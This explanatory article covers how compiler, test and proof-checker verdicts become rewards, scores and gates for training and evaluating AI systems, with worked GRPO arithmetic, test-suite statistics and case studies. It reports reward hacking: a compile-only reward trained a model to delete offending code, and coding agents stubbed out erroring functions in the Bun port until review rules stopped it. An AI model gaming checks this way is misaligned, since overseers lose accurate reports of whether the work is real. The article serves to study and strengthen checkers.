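# Compilers, tests and proof checkers as signals for training and evaluating autonomous AI systems

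## How a pass-or-fail check becomes a reward or a score

A machine-checkable signal is a program's verdict, usually pass or fail, on an AI system's work. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, accepts or rejects a file. A test runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts or rejects a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Developers of large language models reward a model in training for work that passes, and they score finished systems by the share of tasks passed. Some also let a system that edits its own code keep an edit only if the edited version passes.

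Programmers relied on compilers and tests long before language models existed, mostly to catch their own mistakes. Training requires more of these tools, because the model makes millions of attempts and becomes more likely to produce whatever passes, whether or not it is right.

For example, suppose an AI system is asked to write a function `sort_list` that takes any list of whole numbers and returns a list of the same numbers, each appearing as many times as before, sorted from smallest to largest. Given [3, 1, 2, 1], the function must return [1, 1, 2, 3].

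A *specification* takes a task described in ordinary language and states what the work must do, in tests or in logic, so that a program can use it. For sorting numbers, the specification could be a handful of input-output pairs, or it could be two logical conditions: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output is a rearrangement of the input. The *checker* is the program that tests the work against the specification and returns pass or fail. (Many papers call it a "verifier", and often use that word for models as well as programs.) The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces attempts at tasks. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including any commands the model runs along the way.

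A checker can accept wrong work, which is a *false positive*, or reject correct work, which is a *false negative*. Suppose a sorting function is tested on the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list. A function that sorts but also removes duplicates wrongly passes all three tests, because none of the lists contains duplicates. If the checker instead compares printed text and expects a space after each comma, it rejects a correct function that prints its output without spaces. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives the classic example from mathematics: a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

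### What a program's verdict adds to human and model ratings

The older way to reward a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score new answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts two prompts. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. A good answer is clear, accurate and helpful, but nobody can write a rule that decides whether an answer meets that standard. The second asks for the sum of all primes below 20, which a few characters of code can check by extracting the final number from the response and comparing it with 77.

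A *model judge*, a language model that reads work and scores it, runs automatically like a program, but its scores are as hard to check as a human rater's. When two judges disagree about an essay, no procedure settles who is right. When a checker wrongly passes the function that drops duplicates, someone can find the missing test and add it. A program also returns the same verdict on the same work every time, as long as the tests do not depend on timing or chance, and it costs little to run. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question. That comes to about 5.3 million verdicts, more than any panel of human raters could have supplied.

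Another reason DeepSeek kept learned reward models away from its reasoning tasks was *reward hacking*, in which the policy obtains the reward without doing the intended task. Its researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to this in large training runs. Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which policies exploited even fully deterministic checkers, so Lambert's claim that models are robust to over-optimization in domains like mathematics and code looks too strong. The advantage of a program's verdict is that its weak spots, though there may be many, are fixed and open to inspection.

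### When checking is easier than finding

This approach relies on tasks where checking a solution takes less work than producing one. A completed sudoku can be checked with 27 quick comparisons, since each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once, while solving it may take an hour of trial and error. The checker must also confirm that the printed clues are still in place, or one memorized valid grid would pass as the solution to every sudoku. Similarly, one multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. The gap becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long, and internet security depends on it, as John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024).

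Some tasks are easier to check than to do, but many are not. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives examples of both. Among the tasks that are not, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

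Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every program someone might submit, whether it halts. The difficulty is in covering every case, and it also arises with sorting. It is easy to see that [1, 1, 2, 3] is the right output for [3, 1, 2, 1], but `sort_list` has to be right for infinitely many lists, and a few tests sample only a few of them. Wei includes a large website among the things any layperson can check quickly, which is fair if the question is whether pages load, but doubtful if it is whether the site is secure, since security is a claim about every request anyone might send. One remedy is to require the policy to submit a proof along with the function, so that the checker only has to follow the proof.

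In all the easy cases, somebody has already written down what "correct" means. Sudoku comes with its rules. Wei points out that checking becomes trivial for a competition problem once there is an answer key, and for a coding problem once there are tests with ample coverage. The checker applies that definition of "correct" to each rollout with almost no extra work, including any mistakes people made in it.

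Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. His evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to verify and have since been solved. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with. The law is a reasonable bet about where progress comes fastest, but it doesn't cover whether the task as written matches the task people care about.

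### One training step, worked through

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training in which a checker's verdict is the reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts RLVR, which optimizes language models against automatically checkable signals, with RLHF, which uses models of human preference. The term RLVR describes only the source of the reward. A separate algorithm uses the rewards to update the model, and the best known is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts on the same task.

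A training step starts with a task, here the sorting function, and the policy produces a group of, say, eight rollouts. The checker runs on each rollout and returns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose two of the eight pass.

Next the algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

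Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two passes in eight rollouts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A passing rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and a failing one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight values add up to zero.

The standard deviation behind these figures was calculated by dividing by the group size, as in the formula given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size, the default in some software, gives +1.62 and -0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate, along with group size and the variety of rewards.

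The last part of the step changes the policy. For each rollout the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho_i$ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, and maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. A positive advantage makes it worthwhile to raise $\rho_i$, so the passing attempts become more likely, and a negative one pushes the failing attempts down. The clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved by $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction, which keeps one step from changing the model too much. Then the cycle repeats with new tasks and fresh rollouts.

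When the checker gives a single verdict at the end, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt tries three bad ideas before a good one, training reinforces all four. If one of the two passing functions wrongly drops duplicates, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. The harm depends on the kind of error as well as its rate.

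Different numbers of passes in a group of eight give quite different pushes:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

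The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero. (The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The group then provides no training signal about the task, however much computing its rollouts used.

Groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails carry no signal, and they are common. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in about 85% of groups. The share falls to 72% with 16 rollouts and to 27% with 64, the number per question that Shao and colleagues used. Tasks that the policy has mastered also stop providing a signal as training proceeds. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, keeps sampling and discards every group with a pass rate of 0 or 1 until the batch is full of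 groups that carry a signal. With this filtering, training reached the same performance faster.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards the hard prompts, where the policy has most to learn, and narrows training to problems of middling difficulty. The paper's alternative is to generate more rollouts for the harder prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on a hard task, almost every correct rollout is already in a mixed group, so filtering hardly changes the average advantage of correct rollouts. Most incorrect rollouts are in all-fail groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing those groups makes the average advantage of the remaining failures much more negative. The paper concludes that the policy learns more to avoid the failures it has seen than to strengthen its rare successes. This argument is about averages across groups, though, and the positive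 and negative advantages within any one mixed group still cancel.

Dividing by the standard deviation is also disputed. It raises the advantage of a lone success among eight attempts to +2.65, and another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as a bias towards questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would give the group in the worked example advantages of +0.75 and -0.25.

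### Where the method and its name came from

Researchers rewarded code models based on compiler and test results well before the term RLVR existed. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts that CompCoder, in 2022, rewarded snippets that compiled and penalized those that did not, and that CodeRL then used unit tests. The reward in *CodeRL* (2022) had four levels: -1.0 for code that does not compile, -0.6 for code that crashes, -0.3 for code that runs but fails a test, and +1.0 for code that passes every test. *RLEF* (2024) reduced this to a single pass or fail on held-out tests and let the model revise its code over several turns, with error messages and test results as feedback between turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites many systems in mathematics, such as DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5,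 that trained on whether Lean accepted or rejected their proofs.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Lambert, a member of the team, recalls that they nearly called the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They preferred "verifiable" because a unit test can confirm many different correct programs, with no single true answer to compare against. They trained with PPO and used checkers for school mathematics, competition mathematics and precise instruction-following, leaving code for later. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 64.4 to 64.8 on average over all benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because its score was already near the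 ceiling.

DeepSeek-R1 brought this kind of training to a larger scale in January 2025. Its predecessor R1-Zero started from a base model, with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and trained with GRPO on two rule-based rewards of equal weight. One was for correct answers, judged by comparison with a known answer or by a compiler and test cases, and the other was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Its average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, which are the kind the checker could grade. Lambert credits R1 and OpenAI's o1 as the first models to deploy this type of training successfully, and he lists more than twenty further reports on reasoning models from 2025. In late 2026 Gupta and Joshi wrote that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models.

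### The same verdict as a score and as a gate

Scoring a finished system uses the same checker but does not update the model. An evaluator gives the system a fixed set of tasks, such as `sort_list` and a few hundred like it, runs the checker on each result and reports the share that passed as the benchmark score. Evaluators usually keep the scoring tests hidden. CodeRL, for instance, let its model use the example tests printed in a problem to improve its programs, then scored the programs on hidden tests, which are often more thorough and include corner cases. A false positive inflates the benchmark score, which people will quote and compare. It does not change the model unless developers then use the score to choose between versions.

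The third use is as a gate, where a system proposes a change and keeps it only if it passes the check. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works similarly. It generates candidate solutions to a problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, and keeps those that score well. The accepted candidate is the product, and anyone can measure the hexagon again. When the candidate is a change to the system's own code, however, the accepted version writes the next proposal, so a change that passes by mistake stays in the system and affects everything it does afterwards.

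## Compilers and type checkers: what a successful build establishes

Building code is the least resource-intensive way to check it automatically. The compiler checks the code before it runs, so it needs no test inputs or knowledge of the task. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes compilation as a sequence of stages in which the compiler splits the text into tokens, arranges them in a tree with a table of names, rewrites the tree in a simpler internal form, and turns that into machine code. Most of the checking happens in the early stages, and the later ones translate the code that passed.

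Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, checks more than most. Its compiler looks for these things in roughly this order:

| Stage | What must hold | A faulty `sort_list` that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text follows the grammar | A closing bracket is missing |
| Names | Every name has a definition | The function returns `itmes` instead of `items` |
| Types | Every value is of the kind its place requires | The function returns the list's length instead of a list |
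| Ownership and borrowing | Nothing changes or releases memory that other code still refers to | The function keeps a reference to the first element, sorts the list, then reads the reference |

The last row sets Rust apart. In C the equivalent code builds, and if the list has since moved, the program reads memory it has already released. Rust gives every value a single owner and releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Programmers can bypass these ownership rules in blocks marked `unsafe` by using raw memory addresses, which the compiler does not track.

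Most of the training experiments below use Python, which checks only syntax before a program starts. Python detects a misspelled name only if the line containing it runs, so a successful compile establishes much less about a Python program than about a Rust one.

Even in Rust, this function passes every stage:

```rust
fn sort_list(items: Vec<i64>) -> Vec<i64> {
    items
}
```

The function takes a list of whole numbers and returns it unchanged. It compiles because the type in its first line requires it to return a list of whole numbers but doesn't specify their order. A body consisting only of `todo!()`, a placeholder that halts the program when it runs, also compiles.

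### Rewarding compilation alone

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to repair C++ code that does not compile. The full reward function gave credit only if a larger model judged the repair to be genuine, and added a bonus if the code also compiled. To measure what a model learns when only compiling counts, they also trained it with the compiler's part of the reward alone.

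Before training, 63.9% of the model's repairs compiled and 49.9% were genuine fixes. Training with the full reward raised these figures to 81.9% and 70.8%. Training with the compiler alone raised the share that compiled to 97.0% but reduced genuine fixes to 0.9%. In 96% of these successful builds, the model had deleted the offending code. Another model judged which fixes were genuine. Its agreement with the consensus of human experts was only moderate (0.60 out of 1), about the same as the experts' agreement with one another, but no plausible error in its judgments explains a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%.

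Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared five rewards, each used alone, on two models that write a program by repeatedly filling in its masked parts. One reward was for passing tests. The others never ran the code: they checked that the output contained any code at all, that it parsed, how it scored on Pylint (a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style), or how closely it resembled a reference solution. The scores are percentages of tasks on which all three of a model's attempts passed:

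| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Any code present | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their conclusion that the Pylint reward, which uses static checking, is the most reliable of the rewards that don't run code. On HumanEval, a set of short exercises, DiffuCoder gained almost as much from a reward for producing any code as from the Pylint reward, so most of the Pylint reward's advantage over tests can't come from what Pylint detects. Using a syntax reward instead of a test reward halved DiffuCoder's score on the harder LiveCodeBench and doubled Dream-Coder's. The experiment does show that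 a test reward helps little when almost nothing passes. DiffuCoder's test reward stayed near zero throughout training, so nearly every group of rollouts provided no signal.

### Partial credit and error messages

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on execution wherever tests exist, and names the sparseness of that feedback as the main difficulty. A graded reward, like the four-level scale in *CodeRL*, makes the feedback less sparse, which is the argument for using the compiler as a first stage.

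Suppose all eight attempts at `sort_list` fail: three do not compile (-1.0 on CodeRL's scale), two crash (-0.6) and three run but return wrong answers (-0.3). Under pass-or-fail rewards, every GRPO advantage is zero. Under CodeRL's values, the mean is -0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the advantages are -1.19, +0.12 and +1.11, which give the policy something to learn from. But if one of the three that ran is the function that returns its input, training makes that function more likely. Its advantage is slightly larger than a correct function gets in a group where half the attempts pass. If one of the compile errors were a full pass instead, that advantage would drop to +0.15, so the distortion is worst on the hard tasks that partial credit is meant to help with.

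CodeRL, which predates GRPO, compared the reward for each sampled program with the reward for the model's most likely program. A program that failed its tests still received a positive reward if the most likely program didn't compile. Without this comparison, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 2.20% to 1.36%. Training on the reward alone lowered a model's share from 2.00% to 1.64%, and only training that also continued to imitate correct programs reached 2.20%. After training, more programs passed and fewer failed to compile, but more of them crashed. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using four reward levels instead of a plain pass or fail, and RLEF later did not use the four levels.

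A compiler also reports where the trouble is. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes how one system, RLTF, used the messages and their locations to give finer feedback than one number for a whole program. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to agents that edit code over many steps. It defines a potential

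$$\Phi = -w_D D + w_S S + w_A A$$

where $D$ is the number of reported problems, $S$ and $A$ measure the safety of the edit and confidence in having located the right code, and the $w$'s are weights. The agent earns credit when the potential rises. With $w_D = 0.1$ and the other terms constant, an edit that cuts the errors from 12 to 7 earns 0.5, and an edit that brings them back loses 0.5, so breaking and repairing the same line earns nothing. Deleting a function clears its errors too, which is a good reason for the paper's decision to add this reward to the one for completing the task, and not to replace it.

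### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Until 2026 it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from releasing memory too early, twice or never. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported it to Rust in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, chose Rust because its compiler rejects many such errors and its automatic cleanup prevents others. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result, though he is specific about what went wrong.

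The agents translated all 1,448 files before compiling any of them. After they resolved the circular dependencies between packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the work queue. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked through these errors package by package. For each batch, one instance wrote fixes, two looked for faults in them and one applied the corrections.

At first the agents got packages to compile by replacing the functions that had errors with stubs. Sun and colleagues' model had learned a similar trick from its reward, but these agents did it after just being told to get everything to compile. Sumner stopped this by adding a rule that the reviewing agents should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

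Once everything compiled and linked, the program crashed on startup. Work was then guided by the tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and treat Bun as a finished program, so they applied to the Rust version unchanged. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

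Some of the code that compiled had bugs of the kind Rust is meant to prevent. In one case, the Rust code passed a block of memory to a C library that would finish using it a moment later. Rust's automatic cleanup released the block immediately, and the library then released it again. The compiler can't track what a C library does with a memory address, and about 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, most of them for calls like this one. A reviewing agent that saw only the changed lines found the bug.

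Nineteen known regressions still got past the compiler, the reviewers and the test suite, though all have since been fixed. At least two came from mistakes that break no rule of Rust. One was a line that did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig runs that work in every build, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with everything inside it, so the feature broke for users even though it worked for developers. The other was a placeholder constant that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

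Against these, Sumner counts 128 bugs in Bun's last Zig release that the new version fixes. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that this version was already widely used.

### Building a C compiler with GCC as the reference

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that in early 2026, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests because he found that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checker was nearly perfect.

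While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up, since it either worked or didn't, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini used GCC, the long-established open-source compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down which ones caused the failure. This replaced a single pass-or-fail result with many, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and these needed a further search.

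The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but late in the project new features often broke old ones, even though Carlini had tightened the tests to prevent this. To start Linux on x86 processors, the compiler also needed to produce 16-bit code that fit within 32 kilobytes. Its 16-bit code exceeded 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part.

Shape of Code points out that the compiler also fails to reject many invalid programs. This gap is natural in a compiler whose development was guided largely by whether working software builds, because working software gives it nothing to reject. It would be a serious flaw in a compiler used as a checker, because every invalid program it accepts is a false positive.

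### Finding a compiler's own mistakes

A compiler can also accept a valid program and translate it wrongly without warning. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for finding these *miscompilations*, followed up a report that the new compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by another tool, YARPGen. YARPGen computes what each program should print, but Csmith does not, so its users build each program with two compilers, or with one compiler at two settings, then run both versions and compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one build is wrong.

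One program that the new compiler got wrong divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. That number fits in 32 bits only if no bit is used for the sign. Most of the bugs Regehr found involved confusing signed and unsigned numbers or converting numbers between sizes. He shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM (another widely used compiler) as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further programs from each tool exposed no more miscompilations. Regehr still expects more bugs in the parts of C that neither tool generates.

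Mature compilers also have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported finding more than 325 over three years with the Csmith testing tool. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) spent over $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, most of them unconfirmed. These bugs matter little for a training reward, because ordinary programs seldom trigger them and a miscompiled function will usually fail its tests. They matter more when someone has proved the source code correct and wants to rely on the compiled program.

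Comparing two compilers misses any mistake they share, and a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong if the C standard leaves the program's behavior undefined. Codex went badly wrong on one such program, and Regehr had to discard its fix. The method also requires a second implementation. C has several compilers and Bun had its Zig version, but most new software has no second implementation, so somebody has to write down the expected results.

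## Test suites: building one that catches wrong programs

A few lines of code can generate a million input lists for `sort_list`, but a test also needs the expected result for each input. Getting those results is the hard part, and software testers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*.

A person can work out each test's expected output by hand, but the labor involved keeps suites small. A developer can also record a program's current output and require later versions to match it, which catches new bugs but treats any existing wrong output as correct. Most coding benchmarks save labor by running a reference solution on each input and treating its output as correct.

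Reference solutions also have bugs. Each of HumanEval's 164 exercises comes with a reference solution, and in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found faults in 18 of them. Ten got the logic wrong, five mishandled a corner case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten with wrong logic checks whether a date is valid. Its author left out a pair of brackets, and because Python evaluates `and` before `or`, the function rejects the 31st of every month. HumanEval's own tests never exposed this bug. Anyone who had generated more tests from that reference would have started failing correct programs.

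### How many tests it takes to find a fault

The three tests on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list, which the duplicate-dropping function passes, also let through this one, which compares the numbers as text and so puts 10 before 9:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    return sorted(items, key=str)
```

Suppose a fault affects a share $q$ of all inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random, independently of one another. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-q$, so the fault escapes all of them with probability

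$$(1-q)^n$$

If the inputs are lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000, about 1% of them contain a duplicate, so dropping duplicates is a 1% fault. It escapes three tests 97% of the time and 105 tests about 35% of the time. Those are realistic sizes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 105.4 in MBPP+, which adds automatically generated tests. HumanEval+, the equivalent extension of HumanEval, averages 764. The chance that a fault escapes every test is then:

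| Share of inputs affected | 3 tests | 105 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 35% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 47% |

The same formula also bounds the failure rate after a run in which every test passes. Setting $(1-q)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If the failure rate were higher than the bound, at least 95% of such runs would have included a failure. So 105 passes put the failure rate below about 2.9%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes. The approximation is poor for very small suites. After three passes the exact bound is 63%, so the function could still fail more often than it works.

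The choice of test inputs can matter more than their number. If the lists hold five digits from 0 to 9, 70% of them contain a duplicate, and three tests miss the duplicate bug only 3% of the time, far better than 105 tests drawn from the wider range. But no number of single-digit lists will expose the function that compares numbers as text. People who write tests by hand pick inputs where they expect trouble, such as an empty list, and one well-chosen input can catch as much as hundreds of random ones. They also write tests that closely resemble one another, and ten of those may catch little more than one would.

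The bound also assumes that the program was chosen without looking at the test results. Training breaks this assumption because it uses those results to select attempts.

A common way to measure a suite is *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. The body of the function above is a single line, so any test that calls it gives it full coverage, even if the test never checks the output. Line coverage is useful for finding code that no test has run, but high coverage doesn't show that the code produced the right results.

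### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. For any program P, we can write a function that first runs P and then correctly sorts the list it was given. This function sorts correctly exactly when P halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether programs sort correctly could also decide whether P halts, and no algorithm can do that for every P.

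The theorem rules out a checker that always returns a verdict and is right about every program, but it allows more limited checkers. A checker can be right about every program it accepts if it may reject some correct ones. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects some correct programs in order to rule out memory errors outside `unsafe` code. A checker can also require a proof along with the program, or answer a narrower question, such as whether a function sorts every list of at most four digits within a time limit for each list. There are 11,111 such lists, so a computer can try them all.

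The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a perfect checker is not a realistic target, and cites Rice's theorem in support. It has better arguments, mainly that people seldom state everything they want from a program. This would be true even if every property of programs were decidable.

### Generating inputs and stating properties

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ with a system called EvalPlus. For each exercise, ChatGPT used the reference solution and some existing tests to write about 30 new inputs aimed at corner cases. A program then altered these inputs repeatedly, for example by adding 1 to a number or by removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. This is a form of *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many random or randomly altered inputs. Fuzzers often check only for crashes,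 which requires no expected output. EvalPlus compared each tested program's output with that of a reference solution, and the researchers had rewritten and tested all the reference solutions beforehand.

An altered input can break the rules of the task, and then even a correct program may fail. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions such as `n > 0` for 83 of the exercises and discarded any input that violated them. *VeriContest* (2026), a set of contest problems in Rust, uses a stricter safeguard in which a model writes an input generator and a proof that every input it can produce is valid, and a tool called Verus checks the proof.

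The new tests lowered the share of exercises that GPT-4 solved on its first attempt from 88.4% to 76.2%. They also moved Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, ahead of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had led by 73.2% to 71.3% on the original tests, but it trailed by 63.4% to 67.1% on HumanEval+. One program that no longer passed was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. The program had passed all of HumanEval's original tests for the exercise.

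A test suite should keep its original tests when new ones are added. Zhang found that the original and added tests share no inputs on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks, so a program can pass the hundred added tests and fail one of the three original ones.

*Property-based testing* gets around the oracle problem by dropping the expected results. The tester states conditions that every correct output must meet and lets a program generate the inputs. For `sort_list`, the two logical conditions from the specification are enough:

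```python
for _ in range(1000):
    xs = [random.randint(-20, 20) for _ in range(random.randint(0, 8))]
    ys = sort_list(xs.copy())
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

Both assertions are needed, because the first alone would accept a function that always returns an empty list, and the second alone would accept one that returns its input unchanged. The range from -20 to 20 is narrow enough to produce many duplicates and still includes two-digit numbers, so this loop catches both faulty functions.

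Few tasks have a short and complete description. For a compression program, a tester can require that decompressing the output restores the input, but a program that compresses nothing also meets that condition. Such partial properties still catch many bugs, and they work best alongside ordinary tests.

### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures a test suite by planting bugs. A tool makes one small change at a time to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many of the altered versions, called *mutants*, fail at least one test. For example, an insertion sort moves each number left past every larger neighbor. A mutant that moves numbers past smaller neighbors sorts in descending order, and the test on [3, 1, 2] catches it. The same test catches a mutant that never moves anything into the first position. A mutant that moves numbers past equal neighbors as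 well as larger ones produces the same output as the original, so no test can catch it. Testers have to identify such harmless mutants and exclude them from the count.

The three small tests therefore catch both real bugs planted here, but they accept the function that drops duplicates. A high mutation score is reassuring only to the extent that the planted bugs resemble the mistakes programmers or models make.

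Liu and colleagues' attempt to shrink HumanEval+ bears this out. They kept the original tests and added only as many new ones as they needed to preserve some measure of quality. One measure was branch coverage, which counts whether the tests take both directions at each `if`. Another was the set of mutants caught, and a third was the set of wrong programs caught from models other than the one under evaluation. The scores are the percentage of exercises each model solved, so a lower score means that the tests caught more wrong programs:

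| Tests | Average per exercise | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder | CodeGen-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 34.1 | 24.4 |
| Chosen by branch coverage | 11 | 86.0 | 71.3 | 32.9 | 23.2 |
| Chosen by mutants | 11 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 32.9 | 23.8 |
| Chosen by other models' errors | 14 | 78.7 | 65.2 | 29.3 | 21.3 |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2 | 63.4 | 29.3 | 20.7 |

Choosing tests by the mutants they caught worked better than choosing them by coverage for the two strongest models, but no better for StarCoder and slightly worse for CodeGen-2B. Choosing tests by the real errors they caught in other models' programs worked best by a wide margin. About 14 tests chosen that way caught most of what 764 tests caught.

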